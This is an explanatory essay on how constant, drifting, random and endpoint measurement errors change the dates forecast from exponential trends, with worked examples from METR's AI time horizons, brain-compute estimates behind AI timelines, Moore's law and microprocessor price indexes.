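# Which measurement errors change the dates forecast from exponential trends

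## How a measurement error becomes an error in a forecast date

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown this way for decades, and the performance of AI systems on certain tests has done so for several years. The natural measure of exponential growth is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes 1,000 after ten years and a million after twenty.

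On ordinary graph paper, an exponentially growing series looks flat for most of its length and then shoots up, which makes it hard to read by eye. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much height as the step from 500 to 1,000. Every doubling adds the same height in the same time, so exponential growth becomes a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Forecasters extrapolate by fitting such a line to past measurements, extending it to a chosen value, called the milestone, and reading off the date at which the line reaches it.

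A date extrapolated from an exponential trend can be wrong because the growth rate changes, or because the measurements were wrong even though growth stayed steady. The error in the date depends on the size of the measurement error, but often it depends more on whether the measurement error stays the same along the series or changes over time.

### The date formula

Call the doubling time D. After t months the quantity has grown to today's value × 2^(t/D). The forecaster wants the t at which this equals the milestone, and taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives it:

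time to milestone = D × log₂(milestone ÷ today's value)

The base-2 logarithm of a number is the number of doublings needed to reach it from 1, so log₂ 8 is 3 and log₂ 10 is about 3.3. The logarithm in the formula is the number of doublings remaining, N, so the time to the milestone is D × N. "Today's value" means the height of the fitted line today, which may differ from the latest measurement.

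Many of the examples that follow use the time horizon of AI systems. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or another stated success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Its horizon is 4 minutes, so it has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a software engineer 4 minutes. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how hard a task a system can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

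Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that AI models' time horizon doubles about every seven months. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes and chose a milestone of one month of working time (167 hours). The milestone is 91 times o3's horizon, or 6.5 doublings, which take 46 months at seven months each. Adding those months to o3's release date, April 2025, gives early 2029. Their own central estimate was somewhat later, mid-2029, as one would expect given that o3 lay above the fitted line and a forecast from the line starts at a shorter horizon.

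The seven-month doubling time is an estimate from 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The calculations below use D = 7 months, the value used in the 2025 forecast. For a fixed number of doublings and a fixed percentage error, every result in months is proportional to D.

### Level errors

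Suppose that every measurement in the series is too high by the same factor k. On the log scale each point then sits log₂ k above its proper place. The whole line moves up and keeps its slope. A forecaster who trusts the measurements believes that log₂ k of the remaining doublings have already happened, so the forecast date comes out too early by

D × log₂ k

If every measurement is too high by a factor of k, the forecast date is too early by D log₂ k, where D is the doubling time. Measurements that are too low by the same factor make the date too late by the same amount. The size of the shift does not depend on the milestone. With D = 7 months, a twofold error shifts the date by 7 months and a tenfold error shifts it by about 23 months, whether the milestone is two years away or thirty.

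That shift is small for so large an error, and Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they write that their forecast for the coming decade would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the shift falls to 12 months. The statistical reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, but correcting them changes the forecast dates by no more than about a year, because the correction is "just a level-shift".

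Climate scientists have their own words for the same distinction. Ohring, Wielicki and colleagues (2004), in *Satellite Instrument Calibration for Measuring Global Climate Change*, separate the accuracy of an instrument, its closeness to the truth, from its stability, the extent to which its accuracy stays constant over time. They wanted satellites that could detect a temperature trend of 0.1 °C per decade. A thermometer that reads half a degree too warm, year in and year out, can do this. One whose bias creeps up by a tenth of a degree per decade would show warming where there was none. Ohring and colleagues concluded that absolute accuracy matters less for trends so long as the data are stable, and added that stability seems to be the easier of the two to build into an instrument. (Temperature trends are straight lines on an ordinary scale, so the harmless error there is a constant amount.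 On a log scale it is a constant factor.)

A level error can leave the forecast date unchanged, depending on how the milestone is defined. The date depends only on the ratio of the milestone to today's value, so a factor k in both cancels. If the people METR times all worked at half the speed of ordinary professionals, every recorded task length would be twice what it should be. A forecast of when AI systems will manage tasks that take these people 167 hours would still be right, because the horizon and the milestone would both be in inflated hours. A forecast for tasks that take an ordinary professional 167 hours would be 7 months early, because the horizon would be inflated and the milestone would not.

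An error in the milestone shifts the forecast date by as much as an equal error in the level, but in the opposite direction. If the forecaster sets the milestone too high by a factor k, the date comes out D × log₂ k too late, where D is the doubling time. This delay is again the same however far away the milestone is. If the plausible milestones span a factor of 1,000, the forecast dates span about ten doublings, or just under six years at seven months per doubling.

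### Slope errors

Now let the level be right and the doubling time wrong by a fraction e, so that the forecaster works with D × (1 + e). The mistake comes in again at each doubling still to come, and the date moves by

e × D × N

If the doubling time D is 7 months, a 20% error in it shifts the forecast date by 1.4 months per doubling, or about 8 months over 6 doublings and 28 months over 20. An error of 20% is realistic. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days, or about 20% below the estimate to 16% above it.

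The table sets the two kinds of error side by side for D = 7 months.

| Doublings remaining | Milestone as a multiple of today's value | Cost of a tenfold level error | Cost of a 20% error in D | Level error that costs as much as the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 23 months | 4 months | 1.5-fold |
| 6 | 64 | 23 months | 8 months | 2.3-fold |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 23 months | 14 months | 4-fold |
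| 20 | about 1 million | 23 months | 28 months | 16-fold |

The last column follows from setting the two costs equal. D × log₂ k equals e × D × N when

k = 2^(eN)

The break-even factors don't depend on D, so they are the same for a doubling time of 3.6 months as for one of seven. Since 2^N is the ratio of the milestone to today's value, the break-even factor is that ratio raised to the power e, which is its fifth root when e is 20%. A tenfold level error therefore moves the forecast date more than a 20% error in the doubling time does, as long as the milestone is less than 100,000 times today's value.

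When a milestone is only a few doublings away, as the one-month milestone was in 2025, an error in the level can easily shift the forecast date more than an error in the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Over six doublings of seven months each, the factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by 8 months, and a 10% error in the doubling time shifts it by about 4. Over twenty doublings, the factor of 2.3 still shifts the date by 8 months, but the 10% error shifts it by 14.

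### How errors in the points tilt the line

A forecaster estimates the doubling time by fitting a trend to individual measurements, and so needs to know which measurement errors cause an error in the trend's slope.

The usual fit is least squares: of all straight lines, take the one for which the squared vertical distances from the points to the line have the smallest sum. Kwa and colleagues fit the logarithm of the time horizon against the release date in this way. Write t for the date of a measurement, t̄ for the average of all the dates, and u for the error of the measurement in doublings, so that a reading twice too high has u = 1 and a reading of half the true value has u = −1. Sørensen (2025), in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, derives the resulting error in the slope in a few lines of algebra:

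slope error = Σ(t − t̄)u ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

Σ means a sum over all the measurements. The lower sum depends only on the dates. The upper sum weights each error by how far its date is from the average date, counting later dates as positive and earlier ones as negative. A reading that is too high therefore steepens the line if it comes late in the series and flattens it if it comes early. A level error, where u is the same for every measurement, does not change the slope, because the distances from the average date sum to zero. Only the part of the errors that correlates with date affects the slope.

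In an invented example, five AI systems come out seven months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before, so the true slope is 0.143 doublings a month. Their distances from the average date are −14, −7, 0, 7 and 14 months, and the squares of these sum to 490. The slope error is found by multiplying each system's measurement error, in doublings, by its distance, adding the results and dividing by 490. If a tester overstates all five horizons twofold, the results add to zero and the slope is right. If the tester overstates only the third twofold, the slope is also right, but the line rises by a fifth of a doubling. If the tester overstates only the last twofold, the slope error is 14 ÷ 490, or 0.029 doublings a month, and the fitted doubling time drops from 7 months to 5.8.

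### Random noise

Random errors are as likely to be high as low at every date, so the sum in the numerator has an expected value of zero and the fitted slope is right on average. *Simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024), a blog post from a statistics class, explains that the points never lay exactly on the line, and independent errors in the measured quantity add to the scatter already there.

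More scatter does make any single estimate of the slope less certain, but a longer record reduces that uncertainty. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) calculated in *Factors affecting the detection of trends* that, for records such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation, the uncertainty of the slope is roughly inversely proportional to the number of years raised to the power 3/2. A six-year record therefore gives an estimate of the slope about five times as precise as a two-year record with equally frequent measurements, because it has more points and spreads them over a longer period.

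All this assumes that each error is independent of its neighbours. When successive errors resemble each other, high and low readings each come in runs, and a run near either end of the record looks like a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues give an example with monthly scatter of 10% and a trend of 5% per decade. Detecting the trend takes 16.3 years of data if the errors are independent and 23.4 years if the correlation between consecutive months is 0.5.

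Two other kinds of error can look like noise and still bias the slope. One is lack of signal error. *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) discusses economic statistics that miss part of the movement in the quantity they are meant to track. In a growing series, such errors offset part of the growth and flatten the fitted line. If a test registers only nine-tenths of each true doubling, a doubling time of 7 months will appear to be 7.8 months.

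The other kind of error is in the dates. Sørensen shows that random errors in t pull the slope towards zero, multiplying it by var(t) ÷ (var(t) + var(error)), where var is the variance, or average squared distance from the mean. This hardly matters for recent AI systems, whose release dates are public to the day, but it can matter where a historical source gives only an approximate year. For measurements evenly spaced over two years, date errors with a standard deviation of three months would lengthen a 7-month doubling time to 8.3 months. Over six years, the same errors would lengthen it to 7.1 months.

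### Drift, and why long records help

Drift is an error that grows or shrinks steadily over the series. If it grows by some fraction of a doubling each month, the slope fitted by least squares is off by exactly that fraction of a doubling per month. Taking more measurements within the same period doesn't reduce this error.

A longer record reduces the error in the measured doubling time, provided the total drift stays the same. Suppose a forecaster measures a doubling time of 7 months, but over the record the readings drift upward by a factor of two relative to the true values. One of the measured doublings is then spurious. A two-year record contains 24 ÷ 7 = 3.43 measured doublings, of which 2.43 are real, so the true doubling time is 24 ÷ 2.43 = 9.9 months. A six-year record contains 10.29 measured doublings, of which 9.29 are real, so the true doubling time is 7.75 months.

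If the latest readings are correct and the early ones were too low, the forecast date for a milestone six doublings away is 17 months too early using the two-year record and 4.5 months too early using the six-year record. If instead the early readings were correct and the latest are double the true value, the forecasts also start from too high a level. This adds that record's true doubling time to each error, bringing the errors to 27 and 12 months.

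A hidden drift in the measurements adds error to a forecast in proportion to how far the forecast extends relative to the length of the record. If the drift causes a twofold error over the record, extrapolating over as many doublings as the record truly contains adds another twofold error, and extrapolating over twice as many adds that error twice.

A wide range of measured values can limit the effect of an error on the estimated growth rate, just as a long span of years can. METR (2026) argues that errors related to task length should have little effect on the doubling time, because the task lengths cover a factor of roughly 10,000. This is true for errors of moderate size. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so if a twofold overstatement built up evenly across that range, a measured doubling time of 7 months would correspond to a true doubling time of 7.6 months.

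A longer record does not reduce the error from a drift that continues at the same rate throughout. An index that misses 5% of growth every year changes the slope of a sixty-year trend line as much as that of a two-year one.

A sudden error can also tilt the fitted line, as when readings jump because someone replaced an instrument or a set of test tasks. If an unnoticed jump falls at the midpoint of an evenly spaced record, the error in the least-squares slope is 1.5 times that from a steady drift of the same total size. If the jump doubles the readings, a measured doubling time of 7 months would correspond to a true one of 12.4 months in a two-year record, and 8.2 months in a six-year record. A forecaster who knows of the jump can estimate its size together with the trend, but the trend estimate is then less precise. Weatherhead and colleagues found that sudden level shifts can lengthen the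 record needed to detect a given trend by 50% or more.

### Errors at one end of the series

An error in only the newest measurements changes both the slope and the starting level of the fitted line. In the invented series of five systems, the twofold overstatement of the last one shortened the fitted doubling time to 5.83 months and raised the line at that system's date by 0.6 of a doubling. For a milestone six doublings beyond the last system, the true waiting time is 42 months. The fitted line has only 5.4 doublings left to cover at 5.83 months each, so it forecasts a wait of 31.5 months. The error on one system therefore makes the forecast date 10.5 months too early, whereas the same error on all five would make it 7 months too early.

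Errors in the oldest measurements also change the forecast date. If the tester overstates the first system twofold but measures the four later ones correctly, the fitted doubling time lengthens to 8.75 months and the forecast date is 12 months too late. In a real series with more points, each point has less weight, but those at the ends still have more than those in the middle.

METR corrected an error of this sort in March 2026. The mistake was in regularization, the part of the curve-fitting procedure that limits extreme fits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which as a pure level error would shift forecast dates by a little over 2 months at D = 7. Because the earlier horizons changed less,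 the mistake had also made the trend line steeper. There may be a second error in the recent horizons. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines (timed attempts by skilled people) and rely on estimates instead. If those estimates err mostly in one direction, METR may have misjudged how much the trend sped up in 2025.

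## The computing power of the brain: an uncertain milestone on a steep trend

For about fifty years, forecasters have tried to predict when machines will reach human level by comparing the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, which grows exponentially, with the computing power of a human brain. The first figure comes from price lists, but the second is a guess, and credible guesses differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The brain estimate is the milestone, so an error in it shifts the forecast date as much as a level error of the same size in the trend.

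### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job to the retina. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14. Computing capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec concluded that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach the brain's speed before 2030.

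The estimate for the brain depends heavily on how the retina is scaled up. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his 1988 book had put the brain at 10^13 by scaling up from the same retina by number of neurons. He later scaled by volume, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose tenfold. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, writing alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, preferred to count neurons. His counts make the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, which implies 10^12 to 10^13, though he drew the opposite conclusion, that Moravec's figure was too low. His second calculation, based on the signals that pass between columns of neurons in the cortex, gave 10^16.

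Moravec's forecast date hardly moved when he raised the milestone. In 1988 he set it at 10^13 operations per second from a $10,000 computer and expected it by 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he set it at 10^14 from a $1,000 computer, which is a hundred times as much computing per dollar, and expected that by about 2030. At a doubling time of 18 months, a hundredfold increase should have delayed the date by ten years. But data from the 1990s showed the price of computing falling faster, which offset the higher milestone.

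### Eight years for a factor of a thousand

The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers got all the computers. Moravec answered that moving the equipment of 99% of the laboratories to the remaining 1% would give each researcher there 100 times the computing power, or "about a seven year advantage". He was assuming one doubling a year, and a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings. By the same arithmetic, a 100-fold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift the forecast date by about seven years.

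In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied this reasoning to the brain and argued that estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave figures. Estimates from the retina, the hearing system and the cerebellum ranged from 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, and Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be cautious. Simulating every neuron in detail might take 10^19. If his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the Singularity (a vast expansion of intelligence through machines, which he dated to 2045) would come about eight years later. The table compares the delays he gave with those at a constant doubling time.

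| Error in the brain estimate | Doublings | Delay at 2 years per doubling | Delay at 1 year | Delay at 6 months | Delay according to Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 40 years | 20 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 60 years | 30 years | 15 years | 21 years |

In Kurzweil's figures the first factor of 1,000 costs eight years, the second seven and the third six, because he expected the doubling time itself to keep shrinking. The appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains the formula:

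calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The exponent grows exponentially, so the trend bends upward even on a log scale. The formula's doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 in 2023 and 8 in 2046.

Hardware prices have not followed that curve. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of a later forecasting model, estimates that AI hardware provides 35% to 60% more computing per dollar each year, a doubling time of 18 to 28 months. At that pace, if the brain estimate is a thousand times too low, the milestone arrives 15 to 23 years later. Kurzweil's reasoning about level errors was right, but he underestimated the delay because he assumed too short a doubling time.

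### Four orders of magnitude

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the milestone. In a summary for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith reported consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods of estimation. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, a standard unit of arithmetic speed) would be enough to match the brain's performance.

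If this figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the range runs from 10^13, Moravec's 1988 estimate, to 10^17. That is four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the forecast dates span 27 years, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes. If the relevant quantity doubles every six months, they span less than 7 years. A forecast based on the middle of the range could be off by half the span in either direction.

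A doubling time of two years is roughly right for the price of hardware. One of six months or less became plausible only when forecasters added other sources of growth to the price trend, and they had to estimate a separate growth rate for each source.

### Cotra's levels and rates

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, added them in a 2020 draft report usually called "Bio Anchors". She also changed the milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains in its history of the method that Moravec and Kurzweil had worked from the number of operations a brain performs per second, while Cotra asked how many operations it would take in total to train a system like the brain. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in thirty years, and OpenAI had already used about 10^23 to train its language model GPT-3.

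Cotra thought the goal was further away. Her anchors were several guesses at the total computing needed. Most started from the size of the brain and differed in whether the system must learn to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. The highest was the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Her weighted combination of the anchors was roughly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's total, and her median date was about 2050.

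The anchors are levels, as are the 2020 spending and hardware prices from which the forecast starts. Three other inputs are rates: how fast computing gets cheaper, how fast companies raise their spending on training, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. Multiplying the three gives the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, so an error in any of them is a slope error.

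### What the retrospectives found

In 2026, Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Using figures that Crox had taken from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, he found that Cotra had come close on spending and hardware prices but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to grow 30% a year (1.3-fold), but it grew 200% (threefold). The gap is 1.2 doublings a year, or a factor of about 150 after six years.

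Cotra's number came mainly from one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower pace, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Even halving every 16 months would have meant that algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this component than on the other three main components of her model.

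A simplified version of Cotra's forecast shows how much the growth rates matter. Suppose effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. Crox says that a 2023 successor to Cotra's model assumes 2.5-fold growth a year, which gives a date of 2050. Astral Codex Ten puts the expected growth at 3.6-fold a year, which gives 2042. The growth that Epoch measured, 10.7-fold or about 12-fold a year depending on the account, gives 2031 or 2032. For the two slower rates to give a date that early, Cotra's milestone would have to be between 300,000 and 20 million times too high.

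Alexander concludes that the anchors barely mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized system that plans hours to days ahead, hardly changes the forecast.

Crox's own results give the level a larger share. He was revising the successor model, in which Tom Davidson had added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, and which had full automation of the economy arriving around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update* he made two changes and reported the effect of each:

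| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement moved the date by more than the faster growth did. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but in Crox's account 2030 is the average over scenarios that also include the lower requirement. Crox cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations, a factor of 5,000 or 12.3 doublings. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a doubling takes nine months, so by the formula for level errors the cut should bring the date forward by nine years, close to the eight years in the model.

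The correction to the growth rates, however, has better evidence than the correction to the requirement. Epoch measured the growth rates, but nobody has observed how much computing full automation of the economy requires, because it has not happened. Crox inferred the requirement by combining a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research with Davidson's assumption about how much more computing the remaining tasks need. He calls the 2.5% figure hard to ground empirically. The measured part of Cotra's error is mostly in one growth rate. Her estimate of the requirement may also have been wrong by several orders of magnitude, and in a model with growth as slow as hers, such an error would also shift the forecast date by years.

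The corrected rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. It finds that the computing needed to match a capability an earlier model had reached fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that most of that result comes from a few models trained with unusually large amounts of computing, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If the 16-fold rate held for the most advanced systems, the 40 doublings would take 7 years instead of 12.

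Cotra entered her rates as single values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. Her anchors covered many orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the level of computing power required. A comparable spread in the rate of algorithmic progress would have widened the range of dates considerably, because forty doublings remained.

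### Whether the brain is the right milestone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected the whole approach in 2021. In his essay *Bio Anchors*, Alexander picks out the two of Yudkowsky's arguments that he found most persuasive. One is that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all. The other is that AI advances more through unpredictable changes of paradigm than through steady gains in efficiency. An engineer could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and no trend in engine power would have predicted the date, because engineers in 1900 didn't know how to build one. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

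Moravec had faced a similar objection in the opposite direction. Hanson noted that many AI researchers thought their fields lacked encoded knowledge rather than processing speed. The physicist Włodzisław Duch added that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and achieved little. Kurzweil partly conceded the point. He expected brain-scale hardware for $1,000 by about 2020 and the software about a decade later. The hardware trend is not the source of that extra decade.

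The argument about level errors doesn't resolve these problems, because it applies only if human-level AI arrives when computing power reaches a fixed value, which the forecaster has misjudged by some factor. If knowledge is the bottleneck, computing power can pass the correct value without producing human-level AI, so the crossing date is only the earliest possible arrival date. If a discovery cuts the requirement a thousandfold, the date moves about ten doubling times earlier, but only once somebody makes the discovery, and the trend can't be used to predict when that will happen.

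The replies therefore depend on evidence that computing power sets the pace of AI progress, and Moravec's was historical. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI researchers kept working on machines that ran about a million instructions per second, which he blamed for the field's slow progress. After 1990 the computing power available to them doubled every year, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were soon driving across country. He admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received a huge amount of computing power.

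In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends Cotra's model by arguing that progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger data centres, that improvements in method have acted like multipliers on computing power, and that no change of paradigm has occurred on the scale he had taken Yudkowsky to predict. He grants that Yudkowsky was right about the direction, since deep learning produced results sooner than Cotra expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands, because the hard part was estimating how much computing human-level AI needs, and Cotra got that seriously wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised her model, replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates of the computing required.

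## Moore's law and microprocessor prices: an error that compounds every year

The brain forecasts all needed a growth rate for computing power. Moore's law is the best-known estimate of such a rate, and Gordon Moore halved it after ten years. In 1965, as director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, he plotted the number of components, such as transistors, on the type of chip with the lowest cost per component. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through just five points, from 1959 to 1964.

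Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote that the number of components per circuit was growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected it to rise from 50 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975, but ten doublings from 50 give only 51,200. His forecast is close to 2^16, the 1975 value on a trend line that starts with a single transistor in 1959 and doubles every year. That line gives 64 for 1965, so Moore seems to have extrapolated from the line and not from the latest value of 50.

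Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the number of components had indeed doubled about every year, and he split the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and cleverer design, which left less of the chip's surface empty, for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought that chips would keep growing and lines would keep shrinking at the same pace, but that design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This is roughly consistent with his figures, in which chip size and line width supplied 9.3 of the 16 doublings and would alone have doubled the number of components every 1.7 years.

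Doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024 in ten years, and doubling every two years multiplies it by 32, so after a decade the two forecasts differ by a factor of 32. A thousandfold increase takes ten years at Moore's 1965 rate and twenty at his 1975 rate. Moore changed the rate because he expected growth itself to slow, not because he had measured anything wrongly. The opposite happened with microprocessor prices some thirty years later, when chips kept improving but the official figures largely stopped reflecting it.

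### Two ways to follow the price of a chip

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Producer Price Index (PPI) tracks the prices that producers charge. For microprocessors, the central chips of computers, the PPI long used a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price in the previous period and averages the changes. A new chip counts only from its second period on sale, so the index never directly compares it with the chip it replaces. This works well if the maker cuts the price of old chips whenever better ones arrive, because the cuts then reflect the improvement.

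A strict matched-model index misses the improvement in a new chip if the maker leaves the prices of old chips unchanged. Adams and Sawyer (2024) give an example in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*. Intel introduced its i5-6400 chip in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400, also at $182. The new chip ran at 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7, with the same number of processor cores, amount of cache memory and power rating. Buyers got a faster chip for the same price, but the index shows no change as long as each chip keeps its own price.

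A hedonic index estimates the price of a fixed amount of performance. The statistician takes all the chips on sale in two neighbouring years and fits

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficient b measures how steeply price rises with performance, and d measures how much prices differ between the two years for chips that perform equally well. A d of −0.5 means that a given level of performance became 39% cheaper. Linking the results for successive pairs of years gives the index. A faster chip that enters at its predecessor's price makes d more negative, even if no existing chip changes price.

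### Intel stops cutting its list prices

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, built both kinds of index from Intel's published price lists for desktop chips. They measured performance with the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of timed computing tasks, and found scores for 177 models introduced between 2000 and 2013. Their preferred hedonic index used only prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale.

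The price lists revealed a change in Intel's habits. Intel cut the price of every chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters. For chips introduced between 2004 and 2009 it did so in about 60% of cases, and for later ones in about 20%. As the price cuts became rarer, the official index separated from the hedonic one:

| Period | Fall per year, official PPI | Fall per year, preferred hedonic index |
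|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 48% | 42% |
| 2004–2009 | 26% | 46% |
| 2009–2013 | 6% | 42% |

Byrne and colleagues built a matched-model index from Intel's list prices alone. It fell 5% a year in the last period, almost the same as the official figure, so the gap comes from the method, not the chips covered.

Nobody outside Intel knows why its list prices for ageing chips stopped changing. Intel may have kept charging the same prices, or it may have given growing discounts that the lists did not show. According to one report, its rebates to the computer maker Dell came to $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. In either case, a matched-model index built on list prices misses most of the improvement.

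The 42% is an average of four very unequal years. The coefficients for 2009 to 2013 imply falls of about 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%. The fall from 2010 to 2011 accounts for nearly half of the total on the log scale, and without it the average would be 32%. The hedonic index also leaves out chips without SPEC scores, which were cheaper and whose average launch price fell only from $198 in 2000–2004 to $170 in 2010–2013.

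### From rates to dates

A price that falls by a fraction r each year halves in log 0.5 ÷ log(1 − r) years. The halving time is 1.3 years at the hedonic rate of 42% a year and 11.2 years at the official rate of 6%. Falling to a hundredth of the starting price takes 6.6 halvings. A forecaster extending the hedonic line from 2013 would have expected a chip of given performance to cost a hundredth as much after 8.5 years, around 2022. Extending the official line would have given 74 years, or 2087.

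If the hedonic index is right, the official index overstated the price by another 62% each year, reaching a factor of seven after four years. A sevenfold error in the price level would shift the forecast date by only three and a half years if the halving time were measured correctly. When the same error builds up year by year, it distorts the measured halving time, and extrapolating from that shifts the date by 66 years.

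A longer record would have reduced the forecaster's error, because the official index, the PPI, was close to the hedonic index in the early years. From 2000 to 2013, the PPI fell 28% a year and the hedonic index fell 44%. At those rates, prices would fall to a hundredth of their starting level in 14 years according to the PPI and 8 years according to the hedonic index.

All these dates are for the price of a fixed level of performance, but the brain forecasters wanted to know how much performance a fixed sum buys, which grew more slowly. In the regressions for 2009 to 2013, price rises with roughly the 2.6th power of the SPEC score, so a small gain in speed comes with a proportionally much larger rise in price. The same coefficients imply that the score at a given price rose by about 23% a year. At that rate, performance takes 3.4 years to double and 22 years to grow a hundredfold. Using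 the 1.3-year halving time for price to forecast what $1,000 will buy would therefore be a slope error too, even if every price were correct.

### A fixed mark-up

Suppose instead that Intel's list prices had always been 50% above what customers paid. Like any level error, this would leave the slope unchanged, so it would not affect a forecast of when the price reaches a hundredth of today's. But a forecast of when customers pay a fixed sum, such as $5, would be nine months too late.

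Byrne and colleagues rely on this property. They point out that secret discounts on new chips distort their index only if the discounts vary systematically over time or between models. They trusted the list prices of older chips less, because Intel might have discounted those chips increasingly heavily. When they included these prices, the estimated price decline for 2009 to 2013 shrank from 42% a year to 27%.

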